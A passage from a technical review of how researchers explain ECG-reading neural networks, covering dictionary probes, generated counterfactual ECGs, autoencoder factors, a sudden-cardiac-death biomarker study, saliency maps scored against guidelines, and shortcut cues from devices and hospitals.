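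The two results may be compatible, because an entry that is usually inactive can detect abnormal values well and still have a low correlation with the measurement. Suppose an entry is zero for 95% of people and, for the 5% with the longest PR intervals, equals the amount by which their interval exceeds the cut-off. It identifies long PR intervals perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But if PR intervals follow a bell curve, its correlation with the interval is only 0.41, because it is zero for both short and average intervals. Dictionary entries may therefore flag abnormal waves well but measure normal ones poorly. The weighted sum of all units does far better than any single unit or entry, so most of these measurements are spread over many units.

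The random dictionaries used activations from trained models, so the comparison with them shows that learning the dictionary helped, but not that training the foundation model did.

Individual entries also depend on the dictionary's random seed. Duan and Qiu trained three dictionaries for each setting and paired their entries to make the pairs as similar as possible. On a second collection of 100,000 ECGs, the average similarity of a pair (where 1 means the same direction) was between 0.29 and 0.38, depending on the model. The spaces spanned by the selected entries overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. So if one dictionary has a "P-wave entry", another dictionary for the same model may divide the same information differently.

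### Switching entries off

Duan and colleagues tested whether their entries affect diagnosis scores. They trained a linear predictor on the last layer's activations, found the entry that contributed most to its score for a diagnosis, and set that entry to zero in 80 ECGs that the predictor was confident about. The score for left bundle branch block fell by 0.62, and the score for a wide QRS complex fell by 0.40. Removing a random entry, or one that indicates atrial fibrillation, barely changed the scores.

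Most of this result follows from the set-up, so it is weaker evidence of use than it looks. If the predictor's weights are $v$, its score contains the term $z_j\,(v \cdot d_j)$ for each entry $j$, averaged over the patches. Setting $z_j$ to zero removes exactly that term. The researchers had chosen the entry because its term was the largest, so the score had to fall. They had chosen the atrial fibrillation entry to be at right angles to the predictor's weights, so its term was zero from the start. The experiment confirms that a single entry contributes substantially to the score, but the researchers added the predictor themselves, and the test involved no later layer of the transformer.

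Duan and Qiu measured side effects, which the experiment's design does not fix in advance. They changed the five best dictionary entries for a measurement until its readout moved by a set amount, then recorded how far the readouts for unrelated kinds of measurement moved. For ECG-JEPA, the unrelated readouts moved 0.69 times as far as the target, compared with 1.44 times when they changed the model's own units. For the other models, the ratios with dictionary entries ranged from 0.74 to 1.14. Duan and Qiu could move only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements far enough to count, and one of the six models dropped out.

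Changing a dictionary entry therefore affects a chosen wave measurement more selectively than changing a single unit does, though still far from perfectly. Here too, the outputs come from readouts fitted after training. To test the effect on a network's own output, one could take a network trained to diagnose slow atrioventricular conduction, change the PR entry in a middle layer, run the later layers as usual, and check whether the diagnosis changes.

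## Generated ECGs that change the prediction

A counterfactual ECG is an altered version of a real ECG, generated to change the network's prediction. The alteration is visible on the trace, so a cardiologist can compare the two ECGs wave by wave. Switching off a dictionary entry instead changes numbers inside the network, and it is hard to say what that change would look like on an ECG.

A counterfactual ECG can show which measurement affects the prediction, while a saliency map can only show a region, such as the T wave. If the counterfactual's T wave is twice as tall but ends at the usual time, the prediction seems to depend on the wave's height and not on the QT interval.

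### Steering a generator

A generative model learns to produce new signals that resemble its training examples. In *CoFE*, Jang, Song and Jo (2025) use a generative model $G$, the generator, to turn a list of numbers (the latent code) into a 12-lead ECG. They trained it on 300,000 hospital recordings, in competition with a second network that learned to tell real ECGs from generated ones. An encoder, $E$, does the reverse, turning a real ECG $x$ into a code $w_0 = E(x)$ from which the generator can reproduce $x$ as closely as possible.

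The network under study, $f$, then steers the generator. Each step changes the code slightly, in the direction that brings the prediction closer to a chosen target $y$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, \nabla_w L\big(f(G(w_k)),\, y\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step changes only the code and leaves the weights of all the networks fixed. After enough steps, the generator produces the counterfactual from the final code, and ordinary software measures its waves.

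Changing the voltages directly would be simpler, but the result would probably be useless. A ten-second, 12-lead ECG at 500 samples per second contains 60,000 voltages. Suppose a network's score has a gradient of 0.02 per mV, positive or negative, at each one. Shifting every voltage by 0.005 mV in the direction that increases the score raises it by 6. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, that can move the probability of disease from 5% to 95%. Yet each shift is a thirtieth of the height of a P wave, so nobody would see any difference. The generator is meant to prevent such changes, because it has learned to produce only plausible heartbeats.

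### Potassium and atrial fibrillation

Researchers at the same company had introduced this approach as GCX in a 2024 preprint, *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*. Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024) applied it to eight networks. Six of them estimated a known quantity in lead II: the height of the P, R or T wave, the PR interval, the RR interval, or the variability of the RR interval. These six work as a known-answer test. For example, the PR interval in the drawn beat got longer when the generator raised the PR network's output and shorter when the generator lowered it. The generator can therefore draw each of these changes, but the results describe only how the target quantity changed, so they don't show whether the others stayed the same.

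One of the other two networks estimated blood potassium, using 238,262 ECGs from 104,804 patients. The other detected atrial fibrillation, using 21,799 ECGs, of which 1,514 showed fibrillation. Counterfactuals for high potassium had taller T waves, longer PR intervals and wider QRS complexes. Those for low potassium had lower T waves, taller P waves, a depressed ST segment and prominent U waves. As the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose, the P waves disappeared and the rhythm became irregular. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* that all the measured differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

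The *CoFE* paper gives the sizes of the changes for similar networks, tested on 1,000 recordings.

| Prediction raised | Measurement | Original ECGs | Counterfactual ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | P-wave height | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| Atrial fibrillation | RR variability | 46 ms | 85 ms |
| Potassium | T-wave height | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium | QRS duration | 96 ms | 122 ms |

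These changes are large and in the directions cardiologists would expect. But the table includes only measurements that textbooks already link to the two conditions, so it would not show whether the R wave also grew by half or the QT interval changed. The changes are also measured from the original ECGs, although the steering starts from the generator's redrawn versions, so some of the difference could be redrawing error. Measuring the redrawn ECGs as well would show how much.

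Statistical significance adds little here. With 1,000 pairs of ECGs, even a tiny consistent change is significant, and a method that pushes every ECG towards the same prediction will usually produce consistent changes.

Some of the GCX results are also hard to interpret. The preprint's discussion lists a longer PR interval among the changes for both low and high potassium. If the interval lengthens both when the estimate rises and when it falls, the lengthening probably doesn't drive the estimate in at least one direction. Slow rhythms and conduction disturbances, which high potassium can cause, did not appear. Jang and colleagues suggest more varied training data as a remedy. The potassium network may not use these signs, or the generator may be unable to draw them, and the counterfactuals look the same in either case.

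### Changes that only accompany the cue

The potassium result could also come from a network that responds only to T-wave height and ignores QRS duration. High potassium makes the T wave taller and the QRS complex wider, so a generator trained on hospital ECGs may learn to change both together. Suppose each extra 0.1 mV of T-wave height in the generated ECGs comes with an extra 6.5 ms of QRS duration. The network would steer the generator towards taller T waves, and a 0.4 mV increase in height would also widen the QRS complex by 26 ms, matching the changes in the table.

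The general rule is easy to derive for a simple case. Suppose each measurement $x_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent code, that these numbers vary independently with a variance of 1, and that the network's score $S$ is a weighted sum of the measurements. One step of size $\eta$ that raises the score then changes each measurement by

$$\Delta x_i = \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, S)$$

where the covariance is taken across all the ECGs the generator can draw. A counterfactual therefore changes whatever varies together with the score, whether or not the network uses it. Real generators and classifiers are not this simple, but the same mixing happens at every small step.

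By the same rule, a counterfactual can leave out something the network uses. In the earlier example of baseline drift, the voltage in the flat stretch has zero covariance with the score, so the counterfactual would have a taller T wave and an unchanged flat stretch, although the network needs both to measure the wave's height.

The generator can determine whether the counterfactual ECG has a taller, later or broader T wave. Any of these changes would raise the output of the earlier network, which depends on a single voltage on the falling side of the T wave. Steering mostly changes whichever property affects that voltage most when the property varies over its normal range. If T waves in the training data differ more in timing than in height, the counterfactual will have a later T wave, and someone may wrongly conclude that the network measures the QT interval.

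*Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs* (van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce the mixing. It divides the latent code into one part related to the label and one part that isn't. This should keep differences unrelated to the label, such as body size, out of the explanation. But it probably won't separate the T wave from the QRS complex in the potassium example, because both are related to the label.

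Describing a generated ECG in words can introduce another error. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* applied GCX to a network that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle in people with left bundle branch block. According to the text, the network relies mostly on taller R waves and on narrower, shallower S waves, but the caption to the same figure lists a longer QRS complex, a longer corrected QT interval and an altered T wave. The figure shows one representative patient.

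### Autoencoders and the cost of readable factors

Another approach builds the explanation into the classifier. A variational autoencoder compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers, called factors, and redraws the ECG from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing and factors that vary independently. To see what a factor represents, researchers change only that factor and look at the resulting ECG.

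FactorECG, from 2022, was an early large system of this kind. Its developers trained the autoencoder on 1.1 million unlabeled median beats from 251,473 patients and found that it needed only 21 factors. One factor had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate. For other measurements, the strongest correlation for any factor was weaker, at 0.62 with the PR interval, −0.52 with the QT interval and −0.47 with QRS duration. The factors can be read as pictures, but most don't correspond to a single clinical measurement.

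The developers then trained standard statistical models on the factors and compared them with ordinary neural networks.

| Task | AUROC, factors | AUROC, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 35 standard ECG statements | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Weakly pumping heart | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within one year | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Making the models explainable seemed to reduce their performance very little. But for the second and third tasks, large sets of decision trees combined the factors, and these are themselves hard to interpret. A later paper from Imperial College London, *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (2025), criticizes many studies for using complex, non-linear methods that obscure what the factors mean for the shape of the waves. It compared models ranging from ordinary networks to fully interpretable ones on three common ECG tasks, and found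 that interpretability did reduce performance. Its own system, VAE-SCAN, links factors and clinical labels in both directions, so a user can go from an ECG to a diagnosis or from a diagnosis to the typical ECG. *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*, by Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues from the same group, describes training such an autoencoder on more than 3 million ECGs.

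The loss of performance suggests that ordinary networks use cues the factors leave out. FactorECG did worse than the ordinary network on low QRS voltage and on thickening of the left ventricle. Its developers attribute this to the autoencoder not always redrawing the R wave at the right height. A counterfactual from that autoencoder could easily fail to show that a network relies on R-wave height.

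However, ECGs are so redundant that two models could perform equally well while using different cues. Models built on factors also provide little evidence about whether a network trained only on names or diagnoses finds the waves by itself, because the autoencoder, like most foundation models, learned by reconstructing the signal.

### A new sign of sudden cardiac death

*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) reports a study that used counterfactual ECGs. The researchers trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year, using death certificates and ECGs from a Swedish region. They tested it on 113,072 ECGs from 35,417 people, whose data they had set aside until the journal provisionally accepted the paper, and the AUROC was 0.872. Of the 2.2% of ECGs with the highest predicted risk,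 7.0% were followed by sudden cardiac death within a year. The rate was 4.6% among people flagged by the standard ultrasound measure.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers retrained it on single heartbeats and paired it with a variational autoencoder that encodes each beat as 512 numbers. They picked 56 real beats at random and changed each one step by step to raise its predicted risk, stopping after 2,000 steps or when the beat reached the 90th percentile of risk. The altered beats therefore show what moves a beat into the riskiest 10%, which may differ from what moves it further, into the riskiest 2.2%.

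Cardiologists already associated two of the changes with heart disease caused by poor blood supply. The average electrical direction of the QRS complex rotated to the left, which often means that one branch of the heart's wiring conducts poorly. The R wave grew less than usual across the chest leads, a pattern called poor R-wave progression.

The third change was new, as far as Obermeyer and colleagues know. In lead aVL, one of the limb leads, the low-risk beat ended its QRS complex with a sharp S wave. In the high-risk version, the R wave sloped down gradually, with no S wave.

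They then tested this feature without the generator. For each real ECG, they measured how much the voltage in aVL changes from one sample to the next, on average, between the R peak ($t = r$) and the end of the QRS complex ($t = e$):

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{e-r}\sum_{t=r}^{e-1} |x_{t+1} - x_t|$$

A second measure, $D_2$, does the same for changes in slope, so it is lower when the curve has fewer sharp bends. According to the article, low values of the two measures predicted sudden cardiac death in Sweden and dangerous ventricular rhythms in 251,858 ECGs from a US health system, after adjusting for heart rate, intervals and electrical direction. In a smaller Taiwanese dataset, the effects were similar in size but not statistically significant.

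This is a much better check than agreement with a textbook, because anyone can calculate $D_1$ on new patients without using the network. But $D_1$ measures the slurred shape only roughly. Suppose the R wave is 0.8 mV high, the S wave goes down to −0.3 mV, and the voltage returns to zero after 25 steps. The voltage moves by 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4 mV in total, so $D_1$ is 1.4/25 = 0.056 mV. If the R wave falls straight to zero with no S wave, $D_1$ is 0.032 mV, however slurred or sharp the fall. A beat with an R wave of 0.4 mV and a normal-looking S wave of −0.2 mV also has a $D_1$ of 0.032 mV. A low $D_1$ can therefore mean a missing S wave or a small QRS complex.

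The *Peer Review File* (2026) reports relevant results from an earlier round of the analysis. In aVL, a decrease of one standard deviation in $D_1$ was associated with about 0.10 percentage points more sudden deaths, compared with an overall rate of about 0.5%. The listed adjustments do not include QRS height, so small complexes could explain part of the effect. The known change in electrical direction had an effect of about 0.08 points. In these results, $D_2$ in aVL significantly predicted dangerous ventricular rhythms but not sudden death.

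One reviewer asked whether the finding in aVL was consistent across repeated runs and how well other leads did. Obermeyer and colleagues answered that aVL had consistently shown the most visible change. But when they calculated the same measures in every lead, most leads did about as well. $D_1$ and $D_2$ each had an AUROC of 0.58 in aVL, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 in lead III. The full network had reached 0.84 on the same data. The lead with the most visible change was therefore not especially predictive, and the named feature accounts for only a small part of what the network detects. Obermeyer and colleagues accept both points and say they highlight the feature as a source of hypotheses about the heart.

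Obermeyer and colleagues hypothesize that thin, scattered scar tissue breaks up the electrical wave as it crosses the ventricles, though they call the idea speculative. In the few patients who had heart MRI scans, reviewers who did not know the risk scores found more signs of faint, diffuse scarring among the riskiest 10%. This links scarring to the network's overall score, but not specifically to the slurred R wave. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American (*AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*) that much more research is needed before such findings help decide who gets an implanted defibrillator.

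### When the generator is the problem

A counterfactual can only show features that the generator can produce. The sudden-death generator produces one beat at a time, so it could not have shown that the original ten-second network uses irregular timing between beats. An autoencoder also tends to smooth away fine detail, which could account for a reported finding of a smoother curve. However, Obermeyer and colleagues saw the same general differences between real high-risk and low-risk beats, which smoothing by the generator can't affect.

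A quick way to detect missing cues is to compare, before any steering, the network's output for a real ECG with its output for the redrawn version. If redrawing alone lowers the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.9 to 0.4, the generator has lost something that the network relies on.

The opposite failure is a change that raises the score but has no medical meaning. *ExECG* (2026), a software framework for explaining ECG networks, includes a counterfactual that raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. Some of the changes were clinically relevant, but the beats also varied more in height. *ExECG* says this variation is not directly attributable to fibrillation. The GCX preprint reports similar beat-to-beat variation in the QRS complex and treats it as part of the typical pattern of fibrillation. Neither example is enough to tell whether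 the network wrongly relied on the variation, or whether the variation merely accompanied the irregular rhythm or reflects something real.

Other methods constrain the generated ECGs more tightly. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) builds counterfactuals from prototypes and limits how much of the signal changes. *SE-Diff* (2025) builds equations for the heart's electrical activity into a generator. Such constraints should make implausible ECGs rarer, but a plausible ECG can still contain changes that the classifier ignores.

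### Controls for the whole procedure

The shuffled-label test for saliency maps can also show how much of a counterfactual comes from the generator. Researchers would repeat the steering with several networks trained on shuffled diagnoses. If T waves grow by 0.4 mV for the real potassium network but also change by about 0.4 mV, up or down, for the shuffled ones, the size of the change comes from the generator. The real network should differ in that independently trained copies all change the T wave in the same direction.

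Researchers have to make the changes separately to find out which ones affect the prediction. For atrial fibrillation, this takes four versions of each ECG: the original, one with lower P waves, one with more variable RR intervals, and one with both. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.05 for the original, 0.06 with lower P waves, 0.70 with variable intervals and 0.72 with both. The lower P waves would then have little effect on this network's prediction, even if the counterfactual showed them shrinking by half.

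Editing real traces by hand works for this, and so does a simulator. A simple one draws each wave as a smooth bump:

$$x(t) = \sum_{i} a_i \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\theta_i)^2}{2 b_i^2}\right)$$

Each bump $i$ has a height $a_i$, a position $\theta_i$ and a width $b_i$. Moving only the P wave's bump earlier lengthens the PR interval and leaves every height and width unchanged. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* recommends making such changes gradually, for instance to the PR interval or the ST segment, to find where a network's predictions become unreliable. However, someone has to set the values by hand for each disease, which is difficult to do realistically, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine* points out. The network should therefore first give sensible answers on unaltered simulated ECGs.

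A second classifier, trained independently on other patients, can help detect changes that affect the first classifier's score only because of a quirk in its weights. If a counterfactual made for one network raises the other's score by a similar amount, such a quirk is unlikely to be the cause. Both networks could still rely on the same misleading cue if it is present in both sets of training data. In their reply to the reviewer, Obermeyer and colleagues mention several runs of the generator, but not a second, independently trained classifier.

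Obermeyer and colleagues tested $D_1$ in new patients, and their regressions are good evidence that it carries information about the risk of dangerous heart rhythms. That evidence would be just as good if someone had found the measure by chance, so it doesn't show that the network uses $D_1$. To show that, they would need to edit the end of the QRS complex in real beats, keep the height of the R wave and everything else the same, and check whether the predicted risk rises.

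## Agreement with textbook criteria, and misleading cues

The slurred R wave in the sudden-death study was new to cardiology, so researchers could not check it against textbook criteria. Most explanations of ECG networks instead highlight waves that cardiologists already use. Researchers often take this agreement as a sign that the network has learned something clinically meaningful, although a network can respond to the right wave for a reason unrelated to the disease.

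### What "clinically meaningful" can mean

Researchers use the phrase to mean at least three things. It can mean that clinicians recognise a feature, that the feature reflects the mechanism of the disease, or that it predicts the disease in hospitals that supplied no training data. A feature can have one of these properties and lack another.

Pacemakers leave narrow electrical spikes on an ECG, which cardiologists recognise at once. The spikes probably predict heart disease in every hospital, because doctors implant pacemakers in people with heart disease. But the spikes come from the treatment, so a network that relied on them would miss disease in people who have not yet seen a doctor.

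A raised ST segment is a familiar sign closely tied to a shortage of blood in the heart muscle, but *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* reports that the usual ST criteria miss many heart attacks in which an artery is suddenly blocked. Its network, developed and tested on 540,372 emergency ECGs, detects these heart attacks with an AUROC of at least 0.95. A network can find the cases the criteria miss only by using information they leave out, so perfect agreement with the criteria would be a bad sign.

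Hicks and colleagues trained a network to tell men from women using ECGs from one Danish population study, and it was right 89% of the time on ECGs from another. Their saliency maps, made with a method they call ECGradCAM, highlighted the downslope of the R wave. Cardiologists don't use this feature to tell the sexes apart, and nobody has established why it would differ between men and women.

### Bender and colleagues' case for textbook knowledge

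In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Bender, Beinecke and colleagues argued in unusual detail from agreement with textbook criteria. They studied a network that another team had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs to detect six abnormalities, and concentrated on two of them, atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block. They used 200 recordings of each, plus 200 normal ones, from a database collected in eleven Chinese hospitals. They found similar results when they repeated the analysis on PTB-XL, a German database recorded between 1989 and 1996.

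Their main method was integrated gradients, with a flat line at zero as the reference. It gives every sample a relevance, positive if the sample pushes the network towards the diagnosis and negative if it pushes the network away. They averaged the relevance over whole recordings, then over each lead, then over each moment of an average heartbeat.

The average over a whole recording rose with the predicted probability of disease. This had to happen, because integrated gradients only divides up the output's difference from the reference, $S(x) - S(0)$. With 12 leads of 4,096 samples each, the average relevance is

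$$\bar{R} = \frac{S(x) - S(0)}{12 \times 4096}$$

apart from a small approximation error. It is just the network's output on another scale, so this result would hold for any network, whatever it had learned.

The distribution of relevance among the leads is more informative. Lead V1 best separated sick from healthy people for both diagnoses, and textbooks recommend V1 for both. For left bundle branch block, textbooks also recommend the left-sided leads, including V5 and V6, where the R wave becomes broad and notched. But the typical relevance in V4 to V6 was close to zero, and Bender and colleagues accept that the network may not have learned these left-sided signs.

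In the average heartbeat, the QRS complex had the highest relevance for both diagnoses. This matches the textbook criteria for bundle branch block, which widens the complex. The relevance of the T wave matched the criteria only partly. In bundle branch block, the T wave points the opposite way from the QRS complex, but this reversed wave added little to the network's output. A normal T wave in a healthy person counted clearly against the diagnosis.

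For atrial fibrillation, the P wave of healthy people had strongly negative relevance, as expected if the network uses a visible P wave as evidence against fibrillation. This is the study's best evidence, because integrated gradients tends to favour tall waves and the P wave is small. The interpretation could be tested by flattening the P waves in the normal recordings, which should raise the network's output for fibrillation if the interpretation is right.

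The method can't assign relevance to the absence of a P wave, though, because samples at the zero reference always get zero relevance. The positive relevance that Bender and colleagues found where P waves were missing must therefore come from voltages that were present, such as those produced by quivering atria, noise or baseline drift.

The high relevance of the R peaks in atrial fibrillation is harder to interpret. The shape of the QRS complex is much the same with and without fibrillation, so Bender and colleagues assume that the network was using the irregular spacing between beats. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their method whether an R peak matters because of its shape or its timing. They conclude that the network "learned cardiology textbook knowledge" about the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. The results for the P wave and bundle branch block give some support to this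 conclusion, but the R peaks in fibrillation add very little.

### When the set-up guarantees agreement

Hicks and colleagues concluded that their networks analyse ECGs much as trained cardiologists do. The networks' maps passed a useful test, but most of the networks had been trained to measure a wave or an interval.

The sex network had no such labels, so its maps are better evidence of what a network finds by itself. Blanking the QRS complex cut its accuracy from 89% to 62%, while blanking the T wave cut it to 80% and blanking the P wave to 87.5%. The network therefore depended mostly on the QRS complex. The evidence that it used the downslope in particular is weaker. A simple statistical model predicted sex with 69% accuracy from QRS duration alone, and 73% when it also used the heights and timing of the R and S waves, which determine the slope. These extra measurements closed only a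 fifth of the gap to the network's 89%.

*Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, builds in agreement with textbook criteria in a different way. People with this syndrome have an extra electrical connection between the atria and ventricles, which activates part of the ventricles early. This adds a slurred start, called a delta wave, to the QRS complex. The researchers simulated 8,842 ECGs with a digital model of one healthy person's heart, varying the location of the extra connection. Their network was 95% accurate at identifying which of 24 regions contained the connection.

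All three saliency methods highlighted the QRS complex and the delta wave. But the researchers had cut each signal to a 200 ms window around the QRS complex, so there was hardly anything else to highlight. They computed maps only for ECGs that the network had classified correctly, and the expert who had generated the data judged the maps by eye. Lead V2 ranked as the most important, as it had in an earlier study of the same simulated ECGs. The researchers warn that this could partly reflect the heart position of the one person on whom the simulations were based.

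A major advantage of the simulation is that the location of the extra connection is known exactly. The researchers could move it slightly and check whether the highlighted part of the QRS complex changes as the physics predicts. That would test the maps against the mechanism instead of against an expert's expectations.

### From agreement to reliance

The argument from agreement usually has three steps. Guidelines say that a disease shows up in a certain part of the heartbeat, the saliency map highlights that part, and therefore the network relies on the feature that the guidelines describe. A match supports the conclusion only if it would be less likely for a network that doesn't rely on the feature. In terms of odds,

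$$\frac{P(\text{relies} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{doesn't} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{relies})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{doesn't})} \times \frac{P(\text{relies})}{P(\text{doesn't})}$$

Suppose we start out 50% confident that the network relies on the feature given in the guidelines. If that feature is the QRS complex, a map might match it 95% of the time when the network relies on it and 85% of the time when it doesn't, because so many methods favour tall waves. A match then raises our confidence only to 53%. If the feature is a low ST segment, a map might match it 60% of the time when the network relies on it and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so a match raises our confidence to 86%. Chance baselines are therefore especially important when the highlighted wave is the QRS complex.

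Selecting which examples or leads to show also makes matches more common. Bender and colleagues averaged over 200 recordings per group, which guards against picking a few attractive examples. But their detailed plots of the average heartbeat use a different lead for each condition, V1 for fibrillation and aVL for bundle branch block. If each of 12 leads had a 25% chance of seeming to fit, and the leads were independent, at least one would seem to fit 97% of the time. The leads are closely related, so the true figure would be lower. Choosing the lead before computing the maps avoids the problem.

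It also matters whether a mismatch would have counted against the claim, because a match is not evidence if researchers can explain any map. Hicks and colleagues, for example, found an explanation for the unexpected T wave in their PR-interval map. In *Unlocking the black box*, Krishna, Lang and colleagues (2026) applied three saliency methods to a network that detects inadequate blood supply to the heart. The methods highlighted different regions of the same ECGs, and the researchers describe all of those regions as clinically relevant. However, they say that the disagreement calls for further research, and they plan a systematic evaluation with clinicians.

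### Scoring maps against the guidelines

In their July 2026 comparison, Gumpfer and colleagues took mismatches with the guidelines into account. Two cardiologists marked in advance which part of the heartbeat the guidelines single out for each of four conditions. The researchers then took two beats from every recording that a network had correctly classified as diseased, stretched them to the same length, and added up the positive relevance inside the marked part.

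The table shows their scores for some of the maps, rescaled so that a random map gets 0 and a map entirely inside the marked part gets 100.

| Map | Atrioventricular block (PR interval) | Ischaemia (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
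| The same, using only the voltage's sign | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient times input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Plain gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| The ECG itself | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

Nine of the 13 methods did worse than a random map on at least one condition. Someone who had tested integrated gradients only on bundle branch block would have thought it excellent. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank methods by their worst score, reasoning that a hospital chooses one method and uses it for every condition.

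These figures also affect how we should interpret Bender and colleagues' results, which came from integrated gradients. The method agrees very well with guidelines that focus on the QRS complex and poorly with those that focus on low stretches of the signal. So high relevance on the R peaks in atrial fibrillation is close to what we should expect from the method anyway.

Gumpfer and colleagues state that their scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They ran no removal or randomisation tests, partly because altered ECGs may look unlike anything in the training data. A map that copied the cardiologists' marks would score 100 for every network, including an untrained one. Choosing the method with the best score could therefore mean choosing the one that best hides a network's mistakes.

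The scoring is also coarse, because the marks cover the same times in all 12 leads and are identical for the two bundle branch blocks. Relevance in a lead that the guidelines ignore therefore still counts as agreement. The study includes only correctly detected cases of disease, so it can't show what goes wrong when a network raises a false alarm.

### The case for plausibility checks

Plausibility checks are still useful because an implausible map can lead researchers to a real error. In several recordings where the network missed atrial fibrillation, Bender and colleagues found that relevance was concentrated on noise or baseline drift. In one of them, which had a disturbance in V1, the predicted probability of fibrillation was only about 0.008. The maps suggested a cause for these misses, which the error rate alone could not do. They don't prove that the disturbances were the cause, since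 in another recording relevance was also concentrated on a disturbance and the network still gave fibrillation a probability of 0.904.

*Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis* (Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes of a network that distinguishes five fast heart rhythms. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network had sometimes mistaken noise for extra P waves and so diagnosed atrial flutter too often. Such maps are probably more useful for investigating errors than for confirming correct answers, because researchers already know that something went wrong and can test the suspected cause.

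Disagreement between methods is also informative. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that the two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which differed widely on the ST segment, were applied to the same network and the same recordings. They can't both be right about how much of the network's output came from that segment. This argument works only for methods meant to measure the same thing, so it doesn't apply to the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which are meant to measure different things.

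### Cues that come with the diagnosis

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a particular dataset for reasons unrelated to the heart property researchers are studying. The classic medical example, from 2018, is a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* reports that the network could identify the hospital department and equipment, and had learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia.

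ECG research has a similarly clear case. Brisk, Bond and colleagues trained a network to detect a blocked coronary artery (*The effect of confounding data features on a deep learning algorithm*, 2021). They used ECGs from 104 patients whose doctors had briefly blocked an artery with a balloon. The ECGs with a blockage came from the operating theatre. At first, the ECGs without one came from another room, before the patient entered the theatre. The network's F1 score was 0.814, higher than that of any of the three cardiologists who reviewed the ECGs.

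Brisk and colleagues then replaced the comparison ECGs with ones recorded in the theatre just before the balloon was inflated. The F1 score fell to 0.533, about what random guessing would achieve. They concluded that the first network had benefited from differences between the two settings. Its score was therefore not evidence that it could detect blockages. The experiment doesn't show that blockages are undetectable, because they also say the dataset was too small for the second network to learn the task.

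A misleading cue can also be a real property of the heart. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* gives the example of a training set in which most people with atrial fibrillation have a similar heart rate. A network could learn to detect that rate instead of the fibrillation, and would then miss patients whose medication slows the heart. A cardiologist looking at the highlighted R peaks might still assume that the network was detecting irregular timing.

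Researchers can look for some of these cues before they examine the network. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* tried to predict heart attacks from the ECG machine's location, its software version and the cart it stood on. The AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, so those three facts gave the ECG network nothing useful. The check can't rule out cues that nobody recorded, such as the patient's posture or the exact position of the electrodes.

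### A shortcut inside the QRS complex

Many shortcuts would change the QRS complex more than any other part of the ECG, which makes them harder to spot on a map than shortcuts in the flat stretches between beats. Filter settings are one example. ECG machines and software often smooth the signal to remove noise, and smoothing has the most effect where the voltage changes fastest, which is usually in the QRS complex.

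A filter that replaces each voltage with the average over 10 ms weakens frequencies above about 40 cycles per second. If the waves are triangles of typical size, the filter lowers the R peak by about 0.07 mV, about eight times as much as it lowers the T wave's peak (0.009 mV). The P wave's peak drops by about 0.007 mV, and the flat line between beats stays the same.

Suppose that a specialist heart hospital uses this filter, a general hospital does not, and most of the training patients with heart failure come from the specialist hospital. A network could learn to associate a slightly blunted R peak with heart failure. A faithful saliency map would then highlight the QRS complex, removing the complex would ruin the network's performance, and a probe might well decode the height of the R wave. Cardiologists would find these results plausible, because heart failure often does affect the QRS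 complex. None of the results would show that the network had learned to recognise the hospital.

Misleading cues can also come from sources other than filters. Electrode placement, a suspected cue in networks that identify people, also changes the QRS complex. Pacing can mislead a network through the same complex. Pantelidis and colleagues found that their network had misclassified wide QRS complexes from paced hearts as ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that also widens the complex. The diagnosis was wrong even though the QRS complex was the right wave to examine and was indeed wide.

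### Testing on other devices, sessions and hospitals

A shortcut stops helping when its link to the label changes, so the natural test is to use recordings from elsewhere. Comparing sick and healthy people within each device or hospital works on the same principle. Suppose 80% of the sick people and 20% of the healthy people were recorded on device A, and the rest on device B. A network that recognises only the device gives everyone on device A the same high score. Counting ties as half, its AUROC over all patients is

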